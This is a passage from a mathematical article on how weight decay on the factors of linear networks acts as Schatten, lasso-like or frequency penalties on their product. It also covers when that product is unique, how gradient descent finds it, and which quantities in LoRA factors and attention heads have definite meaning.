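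The stronger preference comes with a non-convex penalty when $L > 2$, because the Schatten quasi-norm then violates the triangle inequality. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each have a Schatten-$2/3$ quasi-norm of 1, but their sum has $2^{3/2} \approx 2.83$, which is more than 2. Wang and Jacot (2023) note in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* that the regularized loss can have several local minima with different ranks.

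### Why the architecture matters

The elementwise and matrix calculations both use the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, but the first gives a penalty on entries and the second gives a penalty on singular values. The penalties differ because the factors can absorb different changes of coordinates in the two cases.

In a fully connected linear network, replacing the first factor $W_1$ by $W_1Q$, where $Q$ is a rotation, turns the end-to-end map $W$ into $WQ$. The Frobenius norm of $W_1$ stays the same, so the penalty on $WQ$ is no larger than the penalty on $W$. Applying the inverse rotation shows that it is no smaller either. The same holds for rotations of the outputs, so the penalty depends only on the singular values of $W$. In an elementwise factorization, the factors are diagonal matrices, and rotating a diagonal matrix generally makes it non-diagonal. The rotated matrix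 is then no longer a valid factor, so the penalty still depends on the choice of axes.

In regression with a single output, the coefficient matrix has one row, $\beta^\top$, and only one nonzero singular value, $\|\beta\|_2$. The penalty in a fully connected network is therefore $\|\beta\|_2^{2/L}$, which orders coefficient vectors exactly as the ridge penalty does at any depth. With identical columns and $\lambda = 1$, a fully connected network with three layers gives about $(1.31, 1.31)$, while three elementwise factors give $(2.51, 0)$ or $(0, 2.51)$. Both use the same data, depth and squared penalty on the parameters. Favoring low rank doesn't help select inputs here, because every nonzero $\beta^\top$ already has rank 1.

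Dai and colleagues also consider a multi-output network in which every layer is elementwise except the last, which is fully connected. The penalty on its coefficients is $\sum_j\|\beta^{(j)}\|_2^{2/L}$, where $\beta^{(j)}$ contains input $j$'s coefficients for all outputs. This penalty removes an input from all outputs at once. With two layers, it is the group lasso penalty.

*Convolutional* networks, which slide the same filter across all positions of the input, penalize different coordinates again. The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and it turns convolution into elementwise multiplication. It also preserves sums of squares, like a rotation. A linear convolutional network with one channel is therefore an elementwise factorization in which the coordinates are frequencies. If the filters are as wide as the input, the input wraps around at the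 edges, and the layers have a suitable scale, the cost is

$$\sum_k|\hat\beta_k|^{2/L},$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the Fourier transform of the coefficients.

For two coefficient vectors on four inputs, each with L2 norm 2, the costs with two layers are:

| Coefficients | Elementwise | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The first vector uses one input and all four frequencies, while the second uses all four inputs and only one frequency, the constant. All three architectures can represent both vectors, but the elementwise network favors the first, the convolutional network favors the second, and the fully connected network favors neither. Calling a model "sparse" therefore means little unless we specify the coordinates.

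Godfrey and colleagues extended the convolutional result to several channels, where each frequency has its own matrix and the penalty applies to that matrix's singular values. They also tested whether image classifiers respond most strongly to the frequencies that vary most in their training images, and whether depth and weight decay strengthen this pattern. In simple convolutional networks with ReLU units, the match between sensitivity and training data improved with depth and with stronger weight decay. Deeper versions of the more conventional VGG architecture didn't clearly follow the pattern on natural images, and the predictions could fail in networks with residual connections, which add the output of a shorter path to that of a longer one.

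The theory for linear residual networks suggests one reason why they might behave differently. Suppose $\beta = w + u_1u_2u_3$, and the penalty is the sum of the squares of $w$, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$. The smallest penalty is $\beta^2$ using only the short path, $w$, and $3|\beta|^{2/3}$ using only the long path, $u_1u_2u_3$. For $\beta = 0.1$ these are 0.01 and 0.65, but for $\beta = 10$ they are 100 and 13.9. Dai and colleagues prove more generally that the penalty on a very small map approaches that of the shortest path alone, and the penalty on a very large map approaches that of the longest. The shape of the penalty therefore changes with the scale of the map, and no single exponent describes it.

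Weight decay on the factors of a linear network can produce only some penalties on their product. For networks with a single output, Dai and colleagues show that the resulting penalty can rank coefficient vectors by their $L_p$ norm or quasi-norm exactly when $2/p$ is a whole number. So $p$ can be 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, but not 0.8. No linear network produces the elastic net's combination of L1 and squared penalties.

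### Using factors to make networks sparse

Elementwise factorization is also a practical way to remove weights from nonlinear networks. *Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) replaces every weight with a product of $D$ scalars, trains the scalars with weight decay, and multiplies them back together afterwards. The final network has its original architecture, and the factorized objective has the same global and local minima as the original objective with the penalty $\sum_j|w_j|^{2/D}$.

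One reason not to apply the L1 penalty directly is that its kink at zero makes the weights oscillate around zero instead of settling there under stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train networks. Kolb and colleagues tested this on a small network that classifies images of clothing. Even after they removed the smallest weights, the network trained with a direct L1 penalty needed twice as many weights to reach 80% accuracy as one with two factors per weight, and three times as many as one with three.

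They also compared the method with three established *pruning* methods, which remove weights according to some measure of their importance. The table shows how many times smaller each method could make the number of weights while keeping accuracy within 10 percentage points of the full network:

| Network and image dataset | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | Best pruning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
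| LeNet-300-100, Fashion-MNIST | 362 | 1,422 | 1,442 | 302 |
| LeNet-5, Kuzushiji-MNIST | 78 | 134 | 139 | 37 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1,169 | 1,456 | 1,161 | 721 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 939 | 1,014 | 675 | 218 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 99 | 161 | 113 | 133 |

With three factors, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 kept fewer than one weight in a thousand, but this allowed a large accuracy loss of up to ten percentage points. With a limit of five points, three factors still reduced the network 573-fold, compared with 211-fold for the best pruning method. On CIFAR-100, however, two factors did better than three, and on Tiny ImageNet, four factors gave only a 13-fold reduction, compared with 60-fold for simple pruning. Using more than four factors did not increase sparsity further and made training harder.

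The theorem concerns the minima of the objective, and getting near a good one in training depends on the starting values and the learning rate. If each of four factors starts with a standard deviation of 0.1, their product has a standard deviation of 0.0001, and the signal through the network nearly vanishes. Larger starting values correct the scale, but most of the products are still close to zero and some never recover. Kolb and colleagues therefore exclude very small and very large starting values. The learning rate also has to be high enough. In one experiment with four factors, a high rate removed 99.4% of the weights, while a low rate gave the same test accuracy but no sparsity.

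Even when a network with few surviving weights is highly accurate, a different set of weights may work equally well, as with $(2.51, 0)$ and $(0, 2.51)$. A short list of surviving weights is therefore not necessarily an explanation of the network.

### How the optimizer can change the penalty

The exponent $2/L$ also depends on the training algorithm. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization*, study factors that all share one value, so that a weight is $x = y^K$. With $K = 3$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$ is proportional to $y^2f'(x)$, where $f'$ is the slope of the loss in $x$. Absorbing constants into $\lambda$, plain gradient descent with weight decay stops at a positive $y$ when

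$$y^2f'(x) + \lambda y = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f'(x) + \lambda x^{-1/3} = 0.$$

The second term is the slope of a penalty proportional to $x^{2/3}$, as the theory predicts.

The factor $y^2$ makes the gradient vanish near zero, so a weight that starts with the wrong sign can get stuck there. In an example by Xu and colleagues, the best value is $x = 1$ and training starts at $y = -1$. With a small constant learning rate, plain gradient descent never gets past zero. Dividing the gradient step by $y^2$ solves this problem, but if the weight decay step stays the same, training now stops when

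$$f'(x) + \lambda y = f'(x) + \lambda x^{1/3} = 0,$$

which corresponds to a penalty proportional to $x^{4/3}$. Like the ridge penalty, it is convex and flat at zero, so it doesn't generally produce exact zeros. Xu and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps part of the $y^2$ factor, and report sparser networks than with an L1 penalty at similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They point out that AdamW, a standard optimizer for deep networks, makes similar adjustments to its gradient steps. A network trained with AdamW therefore need not have the $2/L$ penalty that its architecture would suggest.

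## Is the penalized product unique, and does training find it?

Weight decay on the factors of a linear network acts as a Schatten penalty on their product. With three or more layers this penalty is not convex, so several products could tie for the best objective, and gradient descent could stop at a worse one. When the loss is squared error and the data cover every entry of the product, ties almost never happen. Training reliably finds the best product with two layers, but in deeper networks it can stop at a product of the wrong rank.

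### One coefficient at three depths

Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, study the objective

$$\|M - W_L\cdots W_1\|_F^2 + \frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_F^2,$$

where $M$ is a known target matrix. If every factor is a single number, the target is a number $m$, and the product $\rho$ minimizes

$$(m-\rho)^2 + \lambda|\rho|^{2/L}.$$

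The loss has no factor of ½ here, so $\lambda = 4$ is as strong as $\lambda = 2$ in the earlier one-input examples. With $\lambda = 4$, the best products are:

| Target $m$ | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.4 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 9.37 |

One layer gives ridge shrinkage, which divides every target by 5. Two layers give the lasso's soft thresholding, which subtracts 2 from a positive target and returns zero if the result would be negative. With three layers, the coefficient is zero for positive targets below about 2.48, then jumps to at least 1.24 for targets above that.

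The jump occurs because $|\rho|^{2/3}$ is infinitely steep at zero, which makes $\rho = 0$ a local minimum for every target. When $m$ is large enough, the objective has another local minimum at a positive $\rho$. The slope is zero at this second minimum, so $3(m-\rho) = 4\rho^{-1/3}$. At the jump, the objective has the same value at both minima, so $2m - \rho = 4\rho^{-1/3}$. Together these equations imply $m = 2\rho$ and $\rho = (4/3)^{3/4} \approx 1.24$.

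The three-layer problem therefore has a unique minimizer for every target except about 2.48 and −2.48, but the minimizer is unstable near those targets. If noise moves the target from 2.47 to 2.49, the three-layer coefficient goes from zero to 1.25, while the two-layer coefficient changes by 0.02.

### From numbers to matrices

Kamber and Parhi's proof reduces the matrix problem to this scalar one. Let $W$ be the product, and expand the loss:

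$$\|M-W\|_F^2 = \|M\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(M^\top W) + \|W\|_F^2.$$

Suppose we fix the singular values of $W$ and vary only its singular vectors. The penalty and $\|W\|_F^2$ then stay the same, so the best $W$ is the one with the largest trace. By von Neumann's trace inequality, the trace is at most the sum of the products of the matrices' singular values, both sorted from largest to smallest. $W$ reaches this bound when it has the same singular vectors as $M$. With the vectors settled, the objective becomes

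$$\sum_i\Big[(m_i-\rho_i)^2 + \lambda\rho_i^{2/L}\Big],$$

where $m_i$ and $\rho_i$ are the singular values of $M$ and $W$. This is one scalar problem per singular value. A larger $m_i$ never gets a smaller $\rho_i$, so the order stays consistent. If $M$ has repeated singular values, its singular vectors are not unique, but equal values of $m_i$ get equal values of $\rho_i$, so $W$ comes out the same for every choice of vectors.

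The product is therefore unique unless a singular value of $M$ lies exactly at the jump. Matrices with such a singular value form a set of measure zero, so a matrix with continuously distributed random entries has zero probability of having one.

For a target with singular values 3 and 2.4 and $\lambda = 4$, the product has singular values 0.6 and 0.48 with one layer, 1 and 0.4 with two, and 1.93 and 0 with three. Only the three-layer product has rank 1. With three layers, the whole product becomes zero once $\lambda$ exceeds 5.15.

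Only the product is unique. In the scalar problem with $m = 3$ and three layers, each factor has absolute value 1.245, and flipping the signs of any two factors gives another minimizer. Kamber and Parhi show that each layer's Frobenius norm is the same at every minimizer, unless the target is exceptional. In the scalar problem, the objective also has the same curvature at every minimizer, so measures of sharpness cannot distinguish them.

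### When the data cover only part of the product

Almost-certain uniqueness is not special to Schatten penalties. Let $y$ contain the observed values, and let $A(W)$ be the model's predictions of them, which depend linearly on $W$. For any penalty $P$, the smallest value of the objective $\|y - A(W)\|^2 + \lambda P(W)$ is $\|y\|^2 - h(y)$, where

$$h(y) = \max_W\Big[2\langle y, A(W)\rangle - \|A(W)\|^2 - \lambda P(W)\Big].$$

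For each fixed $W$, the bracket is a linear function of $y$ plus a constant, so $h$ is convex. A convex function has a gradient almost everywhere, and wherever the gradient of $h$ exists, it equals $2A(\hat W)$ for every minimizer $\hat W$. All minimizers therefore make the same predictions for almost every $y$. If the predictions determine $W$, as they do when the data include every entry, then $W$ is unique too. Kamber and Parhi add an exact description of the minimizer and of the exceptions.

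The argument also shows what can go wrong when entries are missing. Suppose we know only the diagonal of a $2\times2$ matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&?\\?&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Let $\lambda$ be small enough that the network fits both observed entries almost exactly. With one layer, the missing entries are 0. With two layers, both can equal any number $t$ between −1 and 1, because the singular values are $1+t$ and $1-t$, which always sum to 2. With three layers, the penalty is smallest at $t = 1$ and $t = -1$, where the singular values are 2 and 0. The penalty there is 1.59, compared with 2 at $t = 0$.

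The three-layer tie persists for any other nonzero diagonal, because reversing the sign of both missing entries never changes the singular values. Identical columns led to the same kind of tie, between $(2.51, 0)$ and $(0, 2.51)$, with three elementwise factors per coefficient.

If the inputs are linearly dependent, the penalty can still determine a unique product in a fully connected network. As in ridge regression, it removes any part of $W$ that acts only on input directions absent from the data. The penalty on elementwise factors doesn't do this, as the tie for identical columns shows.

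These arguments rely on expanding a square, so other losses need their own. In classification, the labels take only a few values, so a result about almost every $y$ guarantees nothing for a particular dataset.

### Where gradient descent can stop

Gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero. Such a *critical point* can be a global minimum, a local minimum that is not global, or a saddle. A *strict saddle* is one where the objective curves downward in at least one direction, and gradient descent from a random start almost always escapes it. With two layers, every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle, so gradient descent finds a minimizer of the nuclear-norm problem.

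With three layers, the origin is a local minimum where training can get stuck. In the scalar problem with $\lambda = 4$, moving all three factors from 0 to a small $t$ lowers the loss by about $2mt^3$ and raises the penalty by $4t^2$. However large the target $m$ is, the increase in the penalty exceeds the reduction in the loss when $t$ is small enough.

*A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) classifies every critical point for a fully observed target. At each one, the layers are balanced and the product uses the target's singular directions. The local minima fit the $r$ largest singular values and set the rest to zero, and they can exist for several values of $r$. A critical point that fits a smaller singular value but leaves out a larger one is a strict saddle, because rotating the product toward the larger one's direction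 improves the fit.

To see how the starting point selects the rank, take the diagonal target with entries 4 and 3, three layers and $\lambda = 4$. Let every factor start as $u$ times the identity matrix. The factors then stay diagonal, and the two diagonal positions evolve separately. With small steps, gradient descent increases an entry $u$ only if

$$m > u^3 + \frac{4}{3u}.$$

An entry that starts near zero therefore has to exceed a threshold to grow, which is about 0.34 for the target 4 and 0.46 for the target 3. Depending on the starting scale, training ends at one of three products:

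| Starting $u$ | Final singular values | Rank | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 0.4 | 3.08, 0 | 1 | 18.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.08, 1.93 | 2 | 16.7 |

Every row uses the same data, architecture and penalty, and the unique minimizer has rank 2. A slightly larger initialization would have kept the smaller singular value, but a researcher who saw only the rank-1 result could easily conclude that the penalty had removed it.

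At certain exact penalty strengths, the problem also has saddles that are not strict, where gradient methods can get stuck. Chen and colleagues conclude that at other strengths, gradient descent from a random start almost always converges to a local minimum, though not necessarily a global one. Their analysis assumes orthogonal inputs.

Local minima also affect training in practice. Kamber and Parhi ran 5,000 steps of gradient descent on random $25\times30$ and $50\times50$ targets, with three and four layers respectively, to check that the product collapses to zero above the predicted penalty strength. It did, but because of these minima they had to search exhaustively for good training settings at each penalty strength.

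### One-way jumps to lower rank

Wang and Jacot extend some of these results to matrix completion. They prove that the local minima over the factors correspond to those of the Schatten-penalized problem over the product, and that for small $\lambda$ gradient descent almost surely avoids all other critical points. One of the local minima has the lowest rank that fits the known entries, but finding that rank is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method always finds it. A small $\lambda$ helps gradient descent avoid solutions whose rank is too low to fit the data, but not solutions whose rank is too high.

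Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which here uses one randomly drawn known entry per step instead of all of them, can help training leave higher-rank minima. Wang and Jacot prove that for small enough $\lambda$ and learning rate, SGD always has some chance of moving from a higher-rank minimum to the neighborhood of a lower-rank one, and no chance of moving back.

SGD moves to a lower rank when it happens to draw entries from only a few columns for a long time. Weight decay then shrinks the weights for the other columns almost to zero, so the product loses rank. The product can't regain that rank because, in a deep product, the loss has too little effect on a tiny singular value to overcome weight decay, which is also why SGD can't escape the origin.

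For their experiments, Wang and Jacot chose a problem on which ordinary gradient descent usually fails:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&?\\\epsilon&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The only rank-1 completion has $1/\epsilon$ as the missing entry. For small $\epsilon$, gradient descent almost always fills in a small number instead, which gives rank 2. In one experiment with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a three-layer network was trained with strong weight decay and a high learning rate, which encourage jumps in rank but prevent a close fit. Copies of the network, made at various times, were then trained further with weaker weight decay and a lower learning rate. The main run jumped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps, and only the copies made after the jump got the missing entry right.

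Depth made jumps more likely. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, none of five three-layer networks jumped within the first 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

These results show that jumps can happen, but not that they are common. Wang and Jacot report that it was hard to find a problem where SGD succeeds and gradient descent fails, and that the expected wait for a jump can be "absurdly large". Their proof assumes that each step draws its entry independently, but in practice people usually shuffle the data and use each example once per pass. Given unlimited time, SGD also jumps below the correct rank and ends near a matrix of rank 1 or 0, even if the true matrix has rank 5, so the rank of the product depends partly on when training stops.

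### Training without a penalty

Many results about low rank in deep linear networks concern training without weight decay. If more than one product fits the data perfectly, the starting point and path of gradient descent determine which one training finds. In linear regression started at zero, for example, every gradient step is a weighted sum of the rows of $X$, so gradient descent ends at the perfect fit with the smallest L2 norm. Ridge regression approaches the same fit as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

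Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that a product of two matrices behaves similarly, in that gradient descent with small steps and a start near zero would find the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. Unpenalized training would then agree with training under very weak weight decay. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) extended a proof of the conjecture for a special class of measurements to networks of any depth. But when they used gradient descent to complete $100\times100$ matrices of rank 5 and 10 from few entries, the products had a higher nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. Effective rank measures how many singular values are sizable.

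They explain the preference for low rank by how fast singular values grow. In a network with $L$ balanced layers, a singular value $\sigma$ of the product changes at a rate proportional to

$$\sigma^{2-2/L}$$

times the pull of the loss in its direction. If the loss pulls equally on singular values of 1 and 0.01, both change at the same speed with one layer. With two layers the larger one changes 100 times as fast, and with three layers 464 times. Large singular values can therefore fit the data before small ones have grown much.

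This speed-up is not equivalent to the Schatten penalty. In the special class of measurements, unpenalized training minimizes the nuclear norm at every depth, while weight decay with three layers would favor a small Schatten-2/3 quasi-norm. The same difference appears with elementwise factors. In *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, Matt and Stöger (2025) derive tight bounds on how closely unpenalized training from a small initialization approaches the fit with the smallest L1 norm. That limit is the same for two or more factors per coefficient, but the weight-decay penalty changes with each added factor.

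Two papers from 2020 showed that the conjecture is false in general. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu constructed a $4\times4$ completion problem whose minimum nuclear norm, 400, is attained by a rank-2 matrix. Training from a vanishingly small initialization instead converges to a rank-1 matrix with nuclear norm 20,002.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, went further with a smaller example:

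$$\begin{pmatrix}?&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose during training the bottom-right entry is a small error $e$, the two entries equal to 1 are nearly right, and the missing entry is $w$. The determinant is then about $we - 1$. In the limit of small steps and with balanced factors, the determinant keeps the sign it had at the start. If it started positive, $|w|$ has to exceed about $1/|e|$, so $|w|$ and every norm of the matrix grow without limit as the error goes to zero, while the effective rank falls toward 1. For common random starts, the determinant is positive half the time.

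Adding even a tiny amount of weight decay can change the best missing entry from arbitrarily large to zero, because each Schatten penalty is smallest when that entry is zero and both singular values are 1.

Li and colleagues propose that training follows a greedy process rather than minimizing a norm. Starting near zero, training first finds a good rank-1 fit, then adds one dimension at a time while the fit is still imperfect. They prove this for two-layer symmetric factorizations under technical assumptions and have partial results for deeper ones.

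Low rank can be temporary in this process. Suppose the data include every entry of a symmetric two-layer target with eigenvalues 3 and 1, and the product starts at one millionth of the identity matrix. In Li and colleagues' formula, an eigenvalue $\mu$ emerges at about time $\log(10^6)/(2\mu)$, which is 2.3 for the larger one and 6.9 for the smaller one. The product has approximately rank 1 between those times and rank 2 afterwards. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) gives conditions on the starting scale and step size that guarantee such a low-rank period.

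It is less clear how far the low-rank tendency extends beyond small, balanced starts. In a simulated five-layer network, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) found this tendency for a start near zero but not for one farther away, which suggests that the tendency depends on nearly balanced factors. Without a penalty, training with very small steps preserves any initial imbalance between neighboring layers. Wang and Jacot show that weight decay shrinks this imbalance exponentially, so factors that start unbalanced become balanced during training.

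## What do the individual factors leave undetermined?

With squared error and complete data, an L2 penalty on the factors of a linear network almost always determines a unique end-to-end map, but not unique factors. The penalty removes about half of the freedom to change a hidden layer's coordinates but still allows every rotation, so individual hidden weights remain undetermined.

### The freedom without a penalty

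Let $W = BA$ have rank $r$, and let the hidden layer have $r$ units. Row $k$ of $A$ contains the incoming weights of hidden unit $k$, and column $k$ of $B$ contains its outgoing weights. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$,

$$BA = (BG)(G^{-1}A).$$

The matrix $G$ can rescale the hidden units, permute them, rotate them into each other, or shear them by adding a multiple of one unit to another. Kim (2026) shows in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that exactly one $G$ connects any two factorizations of $W$ with $r$ hidden units, because the columns of each $B$ form a basis for the same space.

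The factors of an $m \times n$ matrix $W$ have $r(m+n)$ entries, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts $r^2$ of these as redundant. With $m = n = 768$ and $r = 64$, that is 4,096 of 98,304 entries, or about 4%. But we can't discard a particular 4% of the weights as meaningless, because changing $G$ can alter all of them.

### What the L2 penalty removes

Now add the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2)$ to a differentiable loss, and let $Z$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $W$. At a stationary point,

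$$ZA^\top + \lambda B = 0, \qquad B^\top Z + \lambda A = 0.$$

Multiply the first equation by $B^\top$ on the left and the second by $A^\top$ on the right. Both now contain $B^\top Z A^\top$, so the other terms must be equal:

$$B^\top B = AA^\top.$$

This is the condition for balanced factors. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) prove in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that it holds at every stationary point, not just at minima. The diagonal entries mean that each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have the same length. The off-diagonal entries mean that, for any two units, the inner product of their incoming weight vectors equals that of their outgoing weight vectors.

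Rotations, with or without a reflection, are still allowed because they don't change the Frobenius norm of either factor. No other $G$ is allowed. With $P = B^\top B = AA^\top$ and $X = GG^\top$, the new factors are balanced only if $G^\top P G = G^{-1}PG^{-\top}$, which rearranges to $XPX = P$. Then $P^{1/2}XP^{1/2}$ and $P$ have the same square, and since both are positive definite, they are equal. So $X = I$, and $G$ is orthogonal.

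With 64 hidden units, a rotation has $64 \cdot 63/2 = 2{,}016$ free angles, so the penalty removes just over half of the 4,096 redundant dimensions. In a deeper network, each of the $L-1$ hidden layers has its own rotation. Kamber and Parhi note that at every minimizer, the singular vectors of neighboring layers match up to sign when the singular values are distinct. This fixes the singular vectors relative to each other but not relative to the hidden units, because rotating a hidden layer turns the singular vectors on both sides of it together.

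Plain gradient descent doesn't select a rotation either. If training starts from rotated factors, every later step is the rotated version of the original step, so the final hidden coordinates depend on the random starting values.

### A 45-degree rotation

Take again the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, which has the balanced factors

$$B = A = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Rotating the hidden coordinates by 45 degrees gives

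$$B' = \begin{pmatrix}1.41&-1.41\\0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A' = \begin{pmatrix}1.41&0.71\\-1.41&0.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

All eight weights have changed, but the product is still diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and the penalty is still 5. In the original factors, the first hidden unit connects only the first input to the first output. After the rotation, both hidden units receive both inputs and contribute to both outputs. The first input even has a negative weight into the second unit, although its overall effect on the first output is $+4$. (A ReLU between the two layers would rule out this rotation, but would still allow some rescaling.)

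Deleting a hidden unit also has no definite effect. With the original factors, deleting the first unit removes the entry 4, and deleting the second removes the entry 1. With the rotated factors, deleting either unit changes the product by a matrix of Frobenius norm 2.5. Kim proves that for $r \ge 2$, deleting one fixed hidden unit can change the product by any amount from its smallest nonzero singular value upward, without limit, depending on $G$. To see how the change can get so large, shear the original factors:

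$$\begin{pmatrix}2&20\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&-10\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two units now make large contributions that cancel. Deleting the first changes the product by 20.4, five times its largest entry.

The penalty for the sheared factors is 255 instead of 5, so weight decay would not leave them sheared. For balanced factors, the size of the change from deleting a hidden unit is a weighted average of the singular values, with weights that depend on the rotation. It therefore lies between the smallest and largest singular values, here 1 and 4. Weight decay thus limits the ambiguity, but a researcher who deletes hidden units one by one to see which matter most could still get changes of 4 and 1, or 2.5 and 2.5, for the same map.

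### Only signs remain in elementwise factorizations

In an elementwise factorization, where $\beta_j = u_jv_j$, the matrix $G$ must be diagonal, or it would mix the coordinates. The L2 penalty requires $|u_j| = |v_j|$, so a positive coefficient has only two possible factor pairs, $(\sqrt{\beta_j}, \sqrt{\beta_j})$ and $(-\sqrt{\beta_j}, -\sqrt{\beta_j})$, and a zero coefficient has only $(0, 0)$.

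Kolb and colleagues plot an example with loss $(1 - 1.5\beta)^2$ and penalty $2|\beta|$. The lasso coefficient is $2/9 \approx 0.22$, and the factorized problem has its minima at $(0.47, 0.47)$ and $(-0.47, -0.47)$. With $s$ nonzero coefficients, the signs of each pair of factors can flip together, independently of the other pairs, which gives $2^s$ copies of the solution, or 1,024 for ten nonzero coefficients. All the copies have the same zeros, and the size of each factor is the square root of the coefficient's size, so reading the factors instead of the coefficients adds no information but isn't misleading.

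### Which quantities have definite values

In a fully connected network, changing $G$ does not affect any quantity that depends only on the product, such as the product's entries, rank and singular values. If the singular values are distinct, the product also determines the singular vectors, up to a joint sign flip of each left and right pair. If two singular values are equal, rotating their left and right singular vectors together leaves the product unchanged.

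Nearly equal singular values cause practical trouble, much like nearly identical columns in regression. Compare

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1.005&0.005\\0.005&1.005\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have singular values 1.01 and 1, and their corresponding entries differ by at most 0.005. But the singular vectors of the first lie along the axes, while those of the second lie at 45 degrees to them. Singular vectors are also perpendicular by definition, so even when they are unique, they need not correspond to separate mechanisms in the network. Parameter decomposition methods, which split trained weights into simpler components, look for other ways to divide the product.

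The spaces that the factors span have definite values too. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that the projector onto the column space of a factor,

$$\Pi_B = B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top,$$

is the same for every choice of $G$. So one can say which output directions the hidden layer can affect and which input directions it responds to, but not which hidden unit is responsible for which direction.

When the factors are balanced, the total squared weight from each input into the hidden layer is also determined, because rotations preserve $A^\top A$. Only the distribution of that total over the hidden units is arbitrary. In the 45-degree example, the total is 4 for the first input and 1 for the second, both before and after the rotation.

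These distinctions matter when comparing models fine-tuned with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices to some of a large model's frozen weight matrices. If two models' factors are the original and rotated pairs above, their $B$ matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.71, even though the models are identical. With a 90-degree rotation, the similarity would be zero. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), which looks for signs of harmful fine-tuning, avoids this problem by comparing the products $BA$ instead of the factors.

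### Attention heads

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many such products. An *attention head* decides how much each token in a text draws on the others. If row vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ represent two tokens, the head computes a query $x_iW_Q$ and a key $x_jW_K$, and the score between them is

$$\frac{x_i\,W_QW_K^\top\,x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The scores depend on the two weight matrices only through $W_QW_K^\top$. Similarly, what the head adds to the output depends on its value and output matrices only through their product, $W_VW_O$. Kim concludes that a measurement made on just one of these matrices describes the chosen coordinates rather than the head.

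The entries of $W_QW_K^\top$ resemble interaction coefficients in a regression. Entry $(a,b)$ is the coefficient on the product of the first token's coordinate $a$ and the second token's coordinate $b$ in the score before division by $\sqrt d$. A single entry of $W_Q$ has no such interpretation, because rotating the queries and keys together changes the entries of $W_Q$ without changing any score.

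Many language models restrict this freedom with *rotary position embeddings*. These divide the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score then depends on

$$W_Q\,R_{i-j}\,W_K^\top,$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation set by the distance between the tokens. A change of coordinates $G$ preserves every score only if $GR_{i-j}G^{-1} = R_{i-j}$ for all distances, which limits $G$ to rotating and rescaling each pair separately. For queries of length 64, this leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096, and weight decay would remove the 32 scales among them.

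So position embeddings of this kind give a definite meaning to pairs of query coordinates, but not to individual coordinates. Each distance also has its own readable product, instead of one product covering them all. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom, because the rotations don't affect them. In *grouped-query attention*, several query heads share one key head, so they must all use the same $G$.

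### Would an L1 penalty on the factors help?

An L1 penalty depends on the axes, so it can distinguish rotated factors. In the 45-degree example, the absolute values of the weights sum to 6 for the diagonal factors and 8.49 for the rotated ones. The only rotations that preserve the L1 norm of every vector are *signed permutations*, which relabel the hidden units and can flip their signs.

But changing the penalty on the factors also changes the penalty on their product. For a single coefficient $w = u_1\cdots u_L$, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives

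$$\sum_{l=1}^L |u_l| \ \ge\ L\,|w|^{1/L},$$

with equality when all factors have the same size. L1-penalized factors therefore put the same power of $|w|$ into the penalty as twice as many L2-penalized factors.

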